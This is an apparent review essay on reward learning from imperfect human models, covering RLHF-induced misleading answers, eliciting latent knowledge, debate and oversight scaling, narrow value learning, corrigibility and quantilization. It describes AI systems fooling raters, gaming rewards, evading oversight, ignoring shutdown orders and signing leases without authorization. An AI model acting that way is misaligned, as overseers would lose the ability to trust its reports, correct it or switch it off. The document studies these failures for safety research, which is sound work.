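Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a large AI system's internal representations. One version of the system would represent what really happened, and another would represent what the rater believes. To get the second, they propose showing the system only what the rater saw, prompting it to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable copy. Limiting what the system sees looks practical when the rater merely lacks information. It is a small change to ordinary RLHF, in which the reward model may read material that the rater never saw. The other two methods are meant for raters who lack skill, and Lang and Forré call this part of their proposal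 the most speculative. They report no experiments. None of the three methods helps with a kind of flaw that raters never detect, since their ratings then give no evidence of how much they would mind it.

### Evidence from hurried evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval produces misleading answers when nobody intends it to. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which. For the question-answering model, Wen and colleagues used two rewards, one learned from ratings of similar arguments and one from general ratings of chatbots.

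| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Training hardly improved the accuracy of the answers in any of the three settings. Each question had two possible answers, so evaluators with an error rate of 58.5% did worse than random guessing. The question-answering model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others.

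The study's design limits what it can show about systems that know more than their judges. Evaluators had three minutes for a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read, and ten minutes for a program. They could have caught many of the errors with more time, so the models' advantage came from the time limits rather than greater knowledge.

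In the programming task, Wen and colleagues based the reward on tests instead of ratings. They had noticed that evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test, an average of 34. The two-test reward agreed with the evaluators' judgements almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). It imitates a hurried judge fairly well, but the researchers thereby built in the weakness that the model went on to exploit.

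A more serious doubt comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), who examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found bugs that they think may explain a large part of the results. In the question-answering task, the training passages were cut so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to be persuasive.

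Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three settings, in which the reward was based on chatbot ratings. With a newer language model and some small corrections, the misleading behaviour disappeared, though the model learned little that was useful. Once they had fixed the main bugs as well, training seemed to make the answers much more accurate. They stress that they don't dispute the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

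The original result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Together, the two studies suggest that a system raises its ratings in whatever way it can. Learning to be right often raises them, but a system that can't learn to be right may learn to look right instead. The worrying case is a task in which being right is possible but looking right is easier. Neither study tests a system that can do things its judges couldn't check even with more time.

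The evidence that AI can change people's minds is stronger. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A system that can persuade someone to donate money can probably persuade them to give it a high rating. But arguments can persuade because they are sound, so these results don't show that training AI on people's ratings moves those people towards falsehoods.

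### Learning the judge instead of the truth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks the problem gets worse as learning gets better. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that raters make errors regular enough for a system to learn. A system that learns faithfully from their feedback therefore misjudges what they want, because it learns their errors along with their wishes. He adds that perfectly maximizing the rewards people would assign would kill them.

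The first part of this argument seems sound if the system's only task is to predict ratings, and Shapira and colleagues' analysis of sycophancy is one example of it. The claim that people would die also depends on the previous section's premises about grave harm.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe a closely related worry in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with a camera so the picture still looks normal. The system may represent the theft internally. We would like to train a reporter, a component that reads those representations and reports whether the diamond is still there.

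People can train the reporter only on cases where they think they know the answer. One possible reporter translates what the system knows. Another predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe and reports that instead. Both give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so no amount of data from those cases can distinguish them. They differ in the cases where the answer matters, when the camera footage is misleading.

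Mistakes in the training data make things worse. If people label 1,000 cases and get 10 of them wrong in a predictable way, the honest reporter matches 990 labels, while a reporter that predicts people's answers can match all 1,000. As in the goal inference problem, training for accuracy then favours the better predictor of human judgements, which is not the one we want. In 2024, Lang and colleagues described the problem as unsolved.

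Some researchers try to read the truth directly from a system's internal activity. One such method had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues tried it on the misleading programs from their own experiment, and it did no better than chance. This may be because nothing in their model's internal activity marked the programs as wrong.

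### Whether strong students outgrow their teachers' errors

The most direct reply to Yudkowsky is that a capable system may learn what its teachers meant rather than what they said. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small language model in place of the human rater. They trained a much larger model on the small one's labels, including the mistakes, and measured how much of the gap it closed between the small model's performance and what the large model could achieve with correct labels. For example, if the small model is right 60% of the time and the large one would reach 90% with correct labels, a large model that reaches 75% with the small one's labels has recovered half the gap.

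On standard language tasks, a model from the GPT-4 family recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2. This is evidence against the idea that a student must copy its teacher's errors, and it fits the earlier suggestion that labels mainly bring out what a pretrained model already knows. However, the large model recovered only about a tenth of the gap on reward modelling, the task RLHF depends on, so the reply is weakest there.

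A large model may also avoid repeating a small model's mistakes more easily than a person's. It was trained on a great deal of human writing and, as Burns and colleagues warn, is probably very good at predicting people's mistakes. Like the reporter, it may then fit the labels best by copying those mistakes.

Later work partly supports this. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that the gains depend heavily on the student and the teacher knowing different things, and that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If so, having one AI system supervise another may remove fewer errors in future than it does now.

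Another reply is to help the judges. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using the same collection of passages as Wen and colleagues but hiding them from the judges. People who read a debate chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without such help. Lang and Forré note that training the debaters to be more persuasive made judges better at finding the truth. This is encouraging because persuasion helps here as long as an equally skilled debater argues the other side.

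Oversight may not keep working as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had weaker language models oversee stronger ones in four games. From the results, they estimated that oversight of a system 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, which is used to compare chess players, would succeed 52% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games, which included finding a back door hidden in code. The overseers were AI systems and the games were artificial, so the figures are weak evidence about any particular human judge. But they suggest that the success of oversight depends on the task, and that debate is among the easier cases.

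## Whether narrow value learning avoids the need for an exact human model

Narrow value learning tries to build useful systems by giving them modest aims, which is one way to keep their work within what people can judge. For example, an assistant that books a dental appointment doesn't need to know what its user wants from life, and the user can easily check the result. A rough human model is probably enough for short tasks like this. Longer tasks require a good model of what the person would accept along the way, but still not an exact model of what they ultimately want.

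### Two meanings of narrow

Paul Christiano describes a spectrum of value learning from ambitious to narrow. An ambitious system learns a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. Over months or years, it may follow subgoals quite different from the person's own if it judges that they better serve what the person really wants. A narrow system learns the subgoals and instrumental values (things wanted as a means to something else) that the person is acting on now. His examples are arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone and fixing a bug without introducing new ones.

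Rohin Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* defines the term differently, as learning to produce the behaviour people want in some limited domain, with no expectation that it will carry over to new circumstances. Learning which food someone likes is very narrow, while working out their life goals and helping to achieve them is very general. This definition concerns what a system does, so the system need not represent any goals. Shah counts nearly all research on preference learning as narrow.

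Suppose Nadia wants to see her dentist on Tuesday. The two definitions disagree about each of these assistants, assuming that each one does its job well:

| What the assistant does | Christiano's definition | Shah's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the way Nadia has filled in her calendar before | Not narrow, because it learns no goals | Narrow |
| Learns that she wants Tuesday and no fuss, then emails her colleagues, changes her train and pays a cancellation fee | Narrow | Not narrow, because it acts in many domains |
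| Touches only her calendar, but arranges it to suit the life it thinks she ultimately wants | Ambitious | Narrow |

A reader raised the first case with Shah, who agreed that the definitions differ but thought they describe the same thing, since a good enough imitator would have to learn a person's local goals. That reply doesn't cover the other two cases. Christiano's definition limits how far a system departs from a person's present plans, while Shah's limits where its mistakes can do harm. An assistant booking an appointment may be following the person's present plans, but it could still do a lot of harm if it has access to email and a bank card.

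### Why a rough model may be enough

Christiano thinks simple error models work in small domains because people behave roughly rationally there. If Nadia picks three o'clock over eight, she probably prefers three o'clock, and the assistant doesn't have to decide whether her whole working life is a form of procrastination.

A narrow system also needs to recognize fewer mistakes. The easy goal inference problem arises when a machine has to do better than the person it learns from. Christiano only expects a narrow system to make changes that people would reliably consider improvements, such as pointing out that Nadia has booked two meetings for the same hour. Where her preferences are vague or inconsistent, he is content if the system does as well as she would.

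A narrow system need not be limited to human levels of skill. Shah notes that imitation limits a system to its supervisor's performance but learning from comparisons does not, because people can often judge behaviour they couldn't produce. Inferring a reward can help even when the aim is only to imitate. In an example from a comment on Shah's post, a person does X half the time and Y the other half, and the system can predict the details of X but not of Y. A system that copies the person does something strange half the time, when it attempts Y, whereas one that infers a reward learns that X must be reasonably good, since the person chooses it, and sticks to X.

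Finally, the assistant can ask questions. If answering a question takes Nadia one minute and a wrong booking wastes thirty, the assistant should ask whenever it is less than about 97% sure. Christiano adds that a system can keep collecting data and asking questions as its relationship with its users changes, so it doesn't have to predict now how they would judge situations nobody has seen yet.

### From small goals to large ones

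Christiano recognizes that people will eventually want machines to do far more than correct obvious slips. A sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and would do things in ways nobody had thought of. He is unsure whether anything short of the ambitious approach can achieve this, but he thinks narrow learning goes further than it first appears to, for three reasons.

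Some instrumental goals are useful whatever else a person wants, such as staying in effective control of AI systems, acquiring resources and influence, and better understanding the world and one's own wishes. A system could learn these goals and pursue them as ably as it can. It would then be at little disadvantage against less careful competitors, and the resources it gathered would remain under human control until people had decided what to do with them. But a system that must choose between money, land and a neighbouring country's goodwill needs some idea of what people will want them for. A rough idea may be enough, just as a good secretary can work from a general sense of what matters to the boss.

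Narrow learning could also help people deliberate. Christiano presumes that errors in deliberation work against what the person is trying to do at the time. Someone comparing two pensions wants to get the sums right, so an assistant that corrects her arithmetic serves a goal she already has. We could then define a good outcome as one she would judge good after long deliberation with such help and many advisers. The presumption is reasonable for arithmetic but weaker for a person who avoids hearing arguments against her political views, because avoiding them is what she wants to do at the time.

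His last suggestion is bootstrapping, in which people and their assistants together carry out plans too sophisticated for people alone. A city might plan a railway with one assistant forecasting traffic, another pricing tunnels and a third drafting contracts, while people decide what the railway is for. No machine has to infer the long-run goal. But people still have to judge whether they want the combined plan, and they may be unable to if it is too complicated to follow.

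Christiano expects that effective narrow value learning would make even superintelligent systems much easier to control, though he says nobody yet understands the relationship very well.

### What the assistant still has to model

A narrow assistant needs to model at least four things: which errors a person would recognize, where the task ends, which side effects matter, and what it means for the person to stay in control. We can compare Nadia's appointment with a year-long job in which an assistant finds new offices for a charity with 40 staff and moves it in.

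| | Booking the dentist | Moving the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizable errors | Nadia has double-booked Tuesday and will agree as soon as she sees it | The director insists on a central address although most staff live in the suburbs, which may be a mistake or a considered choice |
| End of the task | The dentist confirms | Perhaps when the charity moves in, or perhaps after it has replaced staff who left because of the commute |
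| Side effects | A colleague's meeting moves by an hour | Staff, donors and neighbours live with the result for years |
| Control | Nadia can cancel | The director approves each step, but relies on the assistant's summaries and can't easily get out of the lease |

Nadia can answer every question about the appointment in a few seconds, but several of the questions about the charity have no answer until somebody has thought hard about them. The assistant must also weigh immediate drawbacks against later benefits on the director's behalf, and Skalse and Abate's results on discounting show that this can go badly wrong when a model of someone's patience is slightly off.

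The more actions an assistant takes, the more accurate it must be on each one to keep the overall risk the same. Suppose an assistant is right 99.9% of the time about whether its user would accept an action, and its mistakes are independent. If the appointment takes five actions, the chance of at least one unacceptable action is about 0.5%. At ten actions a day for 250 working days, the chance is 92%. Even if people catch and undo nine mistakes out of ten, there is a 22% chance that at least one gets through. Without those corrections, the assistant could make a mistake only about once in 500,000 actions to keep the risk for the year at 0.5%.

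This calculation overstates the danger in one way, because most of these mistakes would be trivial. Real mistakes also tend to share a cause, which makes them easier to notice if someone checks. For example, an assistant that misunderstands one rule may break it hundreds of times and make few other errors.

Asking questions also becomes less reliable over a year. The assistant has to know which of its guesses are doubtful, and a wrong human model can leave it confident when it should ask. A director who receives ten questions a day may also start to approve things without reading them. Christiano says that a system would need a robust grasp of concepts like "meaningful control", but that it wouldn't have to deal with cases where people's intuitions conflict. The director who approves things unread seems to be such a case, since people would disagree about whether she is still in control.

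### Evidence from cooperative games

Experiments with games give some idea of how rough a human model can be and still help. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) point out that a wrong model matters more in cooperation than in competition. An agent that expects perfect play benefits if an opponent blunders, but can lose badly if a partner does. In one example, the agent makes a move that leads to a shared reward of 8 if its partner then chooses well, but the partner chooses badly and they get 1, the worst result in the game.

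They tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, where two cooks share a small kitchen, put onions in a pot and serve the soup. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They trained one neural network to imitate the players in half of the recordings and used it as the human model. They trained another on the other half to stand in for a real partner in tests. Some agents practised only with copies of themselves or with other agents, while others practised with the human model.

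The agents trained without a human model did very well with one another. When paired with the stand-in for a human partner, they struggled to match even a simple imitation of human play. One of them used only one of the two pots and waited there for its partner to collect the soup, but people use both pots, so the partner might be busy filling the other one. The agent trained with the human model did much better.

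Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people to play with the agents. The agent trained with the human model beat the others in three kitchens and roughly equalled the best of them in the other two. It sometimes scored higher with a human partner than two people did together. The human model was crude. It predicted real players much less well than it predicted the stand-in, and it couldn't represent how people adapt to a partner. It still helped, but less than in simulation.

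The same study found that planning needed a far better model. A planner did well with the exact model of its partner but got stuck in loops with the approximate one. This may be partly because Carroll and colleagues had to make the models deterministic to keep the calculation manageable, so the planner expected one particular move in each situation. How good a human model has to be therefore depends on how the system uses it.

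It is also possible that practising with the human model helped only because it exposed the agent to more varied play. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely but can't rule it out. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) gives the idea some support. Its agent, trained to cope with several conventions, or habits of play, was one of four tested with 25 people. In one kitchen, it was the only agent to beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner. If this holds more widely, preparing an agent for the range of things people might do could matter more than predicting any one person exactly.

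In the basic game, the agents know the goal, and the human model only predicts the partner's moves. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a partner with a goal of their own, a player who dislikes onions and gathers only tomatoes. An agent built by an existing method adds onions anyway, so the pair produce worthless soups.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies the harder problem of a hidden goal. Its assistant helps a player build a house in a simplified version of *Minecraft* without seeing the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The pair gains a point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses a point for each error. This is an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a reward but only the person knows what it is. The assistant learns to predict the finished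 house and the player's next action, and uses these predictions to search for useful actions of its own.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. The table shows four of them, with prediction error measured by cross-entropy (lower is better). Cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus the unpredictability of the people themselves.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | Share of house built alone in ten minutes |
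|---|---|---|
| Noisy reward maximizer, close to Boltzmann-rational | 12.2 | 99% |
| Reward maximizer that plans ahead | 6.9 | 100% |
| Imitation of people | 1.9 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 2.0 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The two reward maximizers built far faster than people and predicted them poorly. Imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. The models that combined imitation with planning seemed to produce the best assistants, although they predicted individual actions slightly less well than imitation alone. All the imitation data came from 18 sessions with five people.

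Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant they had trained with the best combined model. With a simulated player, it cut the player's actions from 245 to 179 and built about a quarter of the house. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with its help than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections, so when it had built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

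This is good evidence that a system can infer a complicated local goal with an approximate human model. But the task made this easier. Players could see the blueprint, so they knew exactly what they wanted. Each block was either right or wrong, the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, and nothing outside the grid could be harmed. The assistant therefore had to handle recognizable errors, but not side effects or an uncertain end to the task.

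Laidlaw and colleagues mention the question of control in passing. They tried rewarding an earlier assistant only for the blocks it placed correctly itself, to give it a clearer signal. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant could earn more reward by stopping the player from building so it could place the blocks itself.

They hope to train chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a task in mind, and another would judge at the end whether the chatbot had completed it. Because the judge would know the task, the chatbot would gain less by fooling the user and would have a reason to ask clarifying questions. The human model would be a language model's imitation of a user. The written task description would have to make clear where the job ends and what else matters, which are the hard parts of the year-long example.

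### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent with access to email and a bank account has more room to exceed what its user authorized than a *Minecraft* assistant confined to a grid. A better human model would prevent only some of these violations. The charity's assistant might sign a lease without approval because it wrongly expects the director to agree. Or it might correctly expect her to object and sign anyway, because its training rewarded finishing the job.

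Researchers could separate the two explanations by having a system predict, before each action, whether its user would approve. A better human model should help if the system takes forbidden actions after predicting approval, but won't help if it predicted disapproval and acted anyway. MIRI's researchers drew this distinction between understanding human values and caring about them. Running the system on short and long tasks would also show whether violations increase with task length, as the earlier calculation suggests.

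### Whether deference repairs its own errors

If a system helps people to correct it, its human model may not need to be very good at the start. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, calls a system corrigible if it helps people to find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He argues that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that a system that starts close enough to it will move closer. The argument runs as follows:

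1. A narrow system acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, which include preferences about how it responds to correction. It switches off when the overseer presses the button because that is what the overseer wants.
2. These preferences are easy to predict. A system doesn't need an accurate model of people to know that they don't want it to lie to them.
3. A system that knows the overseer's preferences only roughly can still tell that the overseer would like it to know them better. It will therefore help to improve its own model and will prefer to build successors that are more faithful.

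Christiano contrasts this with a system that pursues the long-term values it has inferred and accepts correction only as a means to them. He writes that the system's human model will inevitably be misspecified, so its conclusions will probably differ slightly from those people would reach on reflection. Even a slight difference makes the system and its overseer adversaries. On this account, an approximate human model is good enough for narrow learning but not for ambitious learning.

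The argument depends heavily on the second premise. A system must be roughly right from the beginning about what counts as a correction and who may give one, or it may defer in the wrong cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected that such things seem easy only from a human point of view. Christiano replies that judging whether a plan would mislead someone is objectively easier than devising the plan, so any system clever enough to deceive people should also be able to predict that they would object. He admits that this mostly applies to situations like those in training, and that learned corrigibility does not protect adequately against a system's learning being unreliable in other situations.

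Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, builds his objection on that gap. He compares AI developers to engineers who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. They will find and fix the leaks, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and for that they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. The equivalent of the storm is a system that has run many research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought at length about its own goals. Developers can train away each fault they see, but they may only be teaching the system to pass their tests. The system can't help much either, because it too is guessing about how it will change.

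A falling number of faults may be misleading. Suppose a system's error starts at 1 unit, and each round of correction removes half of the error people can see. If they can see all of it, about 0.03 units remain after five rounds. If a fifth of the error shows up only in conditions they can't test, 0.225 units remain. The system looks almost perfect because the visible error has fallen by 97%, but more than a fifth of the original error is still there.

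Gillen concludes that this path is "near guaranteed to fail". He bases this on gut-level estimates of how many hidden flaws could survive testing, which he acknowledges are hard to make without bias. Readers of his post asked why a system couldn't report its doubts as they arose. People who lose their religious faith, for example, often do so in stages, which leaves time for someone to notice. Gillen accepts this could happen but expects many changes to be quick, because realizing that a habit works against one's goals can take only a moment. The disagreement seems to depend on how much warning a changing system would give, and nobody has measured that in a system able to redesign itself.

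Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, points out that even if correction worked perfectly, overseers may have distorted preferences. They may give too much weight to a fashionable ideology, refuse to hear arguments against it, or make innocent mistakes with dangerous new technology. A corrigible system would help them do these things. We could call the outcome safe only by assuming that people and their systems together tend towards people's true values, if people have such values and can be wrong about them. But if there is a broad basin of attraction around human values, an ambitious learner that starts out slightly wrong might also move towards them, and narrow learning would lose much of its claimed advantage.

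One reply to Dai is that a corrigible system at least avoids locking in a wrong guess, since people can change their minds later. Dai doubts this, because people who dislike changing their minds could use such a system to make their errors permanent. He adds that an ambitious learner might make the danger easier to see, since people could examine what it had learned about their habits of thought and find those habits unsafe.

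## How to act on a human model known to be wrong

A corrigible system defers to people because it has learned that they want it to. Uncertainty about what a person wants could give a system another reason to defer, because the person's instructions are informative and the system does better by following them. That reason disappears as the system becomes confident, which can happen even when it is wrong.

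Suppose a coffee machine models each spoon of sugar as changing its owner's enjoyment by the same amount. It starts with equal probability on two hypotheses, that each spoon adds 0.15 units and that each spoon subtracts 0.15. The owner actually likes exactly one spoon, so neither hypothesis is true and realizability fails. She orders one spoon 80% of the time, two spoons 15% and none 5%. By the Boltzmann formula, orders for two spoons favour the first hypothesis, orders for none favour the second, and orders for one favour neither. More evidence therefore increases the machine's confidence in the false hypothesis that more sugar is always better. After 100 orders it assigns that hypothesis 95% probability, and after 200 it assigns 99.8%. If it is allowed to overrule her, it will serve two spoons whatever she orders.

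### When a robot stops listening

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study robots in a similar position. At each step a person orders an action, and the robot either follows the order or does what seems best given its current estimate of what the person wants. They prove that if the robot's model is correct, the ideal version of this robot does at least as well as one that follows every order, and strictly better if the person sometimes makes mistakes. A robot that learns well ends up following only the orders that are right.

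The result changes when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations with ten relevant features, robots that lacked some of them obeyed less than they should have, and could earn less than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the true model, but still earned more than one that simply followed orders. The coffee machine example shows why a missing feature leads to disobedience. If the machine assumes that every spoon changes the owner's enjoyment by the same amount, the best number of spoons is none or two, and one spoon can at most tie with them, so the machine can only interpret her usual order of one spoon as a mistake.

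*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) extends the analysis to shutdown commands. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In one case out of ten, a programming error reverses a sign, and the robot values the −50 outcome at 54. The faulty robot then expects the risky action to be better under both hypotheses, so no order can change its choice. The robot therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, and the average result is about −1 even with the best possible orders.

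Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because being switched off is worth 0 and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from staying on. If programmers hard-wire the robot to obey the switch, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works, it does, and the average turns negative again.

The fault in this example is in the reward function, not the model of how people choose. Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same failure and that a wrong discount rate can cause related ones. He would make shutdown depend on a small module that programmers can verify, because he thinks it unrealistic to expect the rest of the system to be free of errors.

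### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

The coffee machine's records contain clear evidence that its model of the owner is wrong. For any value the owner might place on sugar, the Boltzmann formula predicts one spoon in at most a third of orders, but the owner ordered one spoon 80 times in 100. Bayesian updating doesn't detect this mismatch because it only compares the hypotheses with one another.

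Milli and colleagues propose a test that uses such signs. The robot obeys every order for a trial period (ten orders in their simulations). Then, for each order separately, it finds the reward that best explains the order and checks whether acting on that reward would have meant following the order. A robot with the right features should pass almost every time. If the robot often fails, it keeps obeying. In simulations, robots with this test did better than robots without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing.

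The test assumes that the robot perceives the person's actions correctly. Carey describes a robot that uses one label for two actions, one good and one bad, and always performs the bad one when it acts on the label. The person keeps choosing the good action, and the robot predicts the label perfectly. It therefore passes the test and performs the bad action from then on. If the good action was switching off, the robot ignores every shutdown order.

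*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses β, a measure of how rational a person seems, as the warning sign. Learners usually fix β in advance, but the robot in this paper fixes the scale of the rewards and estimates β together with the reward. If the coffee machine fixed the value of a spoon at 1 or −1, its best estimate of β would be about 0.15, meaning the owner's orders look almost random. If she wanted as much sugar as possible and ordered two spoons 95% of the time, the estimate would be about 3. When β is low under every hypothesis, the robot can stop and ask, ignore the person's input, or fall back on what it believed before.

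The researchers tested the idea on a robot arm that carried a cup and could represent three concerns: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. Twelve people guided the arm by hand. When they had to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the right hypothesis. When they had to keep the arm away from their own bodies, a concern the robot could not represent, β was low for every hypothesis.

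In a further study, 12 participants corrected the arm while it moved. If a correction concerned something the robot couldn't represent, estimating β led to significantly better behaviour than holding it fixed. If the robot could represent it, the two methods did about equally well. No theorem guarantees the performance of estimating β, but in this study it did little harm when the model was right.

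The method fails when a wrong hypothesis happens to fit the person's input. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that people cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as robots consider more hypotheses, because almost any single input will fit at least one of them. This complicates Milli and colleagues' advice to give robots more complex models. Extra features help if they include what matters to the person, but otherwise they can hide the fact that the model is missing something.

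Tests of fit are severely limited in their ability to reveal bias in RLHF reward models because these models are so flexible. In the medical example, the fitted Bradley-Terry model predicts people's choices perfectly, so no test of fit on that pair of answers could reveal the bias.

### Optimizing less

Developers can limit the damage from an error even if they can't detect it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes Jessica Taylor's proposal for a system called a quantilizer. It ranks the base policy's possible actions by learned reward, then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often the base policy takes them.

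In Gans's example with three answers, the top tenth consists of all of answer C's 2% and 8% from answer A, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives C 20% of the time and A 80%. The mean true quality is 0.80, compared with 0.743 for the base policy and 0.4 for full maximization. With q = 0.5 the mean rises to 0.88, slightly better than any KL penalty achieves in this example, but with q = 0.05 it falls to 0.70, which is worse than the base policy.

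Taylor's guarantee holds because a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. If the base policy does 0.01 units of harm on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most 0.1 units on average, however wrong the learned reward is. Taylor also shows that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected learned reward.

The KL penalty limits only the average distance from the base policy, so in Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed example, answers that the base policy gives once in a trillion times could still appear once in a thousand. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would give those answers at most once in 100 billion times. Its KL divergence from the base policy is at most log(1/q), so the law relating useful KL divergence to the amount of data also suggests how small q can usefully be.

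The guarantee requires a base policy that rarely does serious harm. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to a large heap of apples with a single rotten one, where an apple picked at random is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected it. They also ask where a trustworthy distribution of actions would come from. Human behaviour is one candidate, but it is a poor guide to tasks that no person has done, and a system trained to imitate people may imitate them badly.

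The protection also weakens over a series of decisions. MIRI says that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and this is probably because the increases in risk multiply. If a system makes ten decisions in a row with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence of actions can become ten billion times as likely as under the base policy. Applying the method once to whole plans would avoid this multiplication, but the base policy would have to produce good plans often enough to sample from.

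In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) works out when the guarantee holds by dividing true value into the reward the system has learned and a hidden part. Suppose the hidden part is never positive and averages at least −k under the base policy. The quantilizer's true value is then at least its learned reward minus k/q, and no other way of choosing among the demonstrated actions has a better guarantee.

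The guarantee disappears if the hidden part can be positive without limit. Carey proves that only exact imitation has any guarantee in that case. Suppose half of the base policy's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden cost of 100. The base policy looks harmless because these average to zero, but the top half by learned reward might contain only the costly actions. A learned reward that misses benefits can therefore be as dangerous for a quantilizer as one that misses harms.

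His experiments had mixed results. In one, the learned reward for a simulated hopping robot was how far it leaned forward, so the fully optimized agent fell over. In another, a pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points. In a third, a car was supposed to reach a finish line but stayed on a hill because it was rewarded for being far to the right. Quantilizers beat the optimized agents in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. The guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, but these agents learned an approximation from a limited number of demonstrations.

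### Choosing for the worst case

Unlike a quantilizer, pessimistic methods use an estimate of how wrong the learned reward might be. They define a set of rewards close enough to the learned one to be plausible, then choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across that set.

The result depends on what "worst" means. Suppose the learned reward for the medical question scores the confident wrong answer B half a unit above the correct answer A, and developers believe that the errors in the two scores add up to at most 1.5 units. The true difference could then be anywhere from 1 unit in A's favor to 2 units in B's.

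One method maximizes the worst-case value. The worst error takes 1.5 units off whichever answer the system gives more often, so the system gives each answer half the time. The other method minimizes the worst-case regret. If A is really better by 1, the system loses 1 unit by giving B, and if B is really better by 2, it loses 2 units by giving A. Giving B two-thirds of the time makes the expected loss two-thirds of a unit in both cases, and no other policy has a lower maximum expected loss.

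Wang and colleagues propose the second method for RLHF and call it distributionally robust regret optimization. They show that for each prompt, the ideal policy spreads probability over the answers with the highest learned rewards, and over more of them as the allowed error grows. Because training can't list every possible answer, their algorithm samples a group of answers and adds a bonus to the learned reward of those that would cause the most regret if the system gave them too rarely. The allowed error grows as the system moves away from the base policy, because the reward model is probably less reliable there.

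They tested the algorithm on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, using a second reward model as the true reward. At its best point in training, the new method improved true reward by 1.43 units over the base policy. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms improved it by 1.27 and 1.20, and averaging several reward models improved it by 0.94. The method based on worst-case value improved it by 0.79, so this form of pessimism did worse than the standard algorithms, which have no protection against errors in the reward model.

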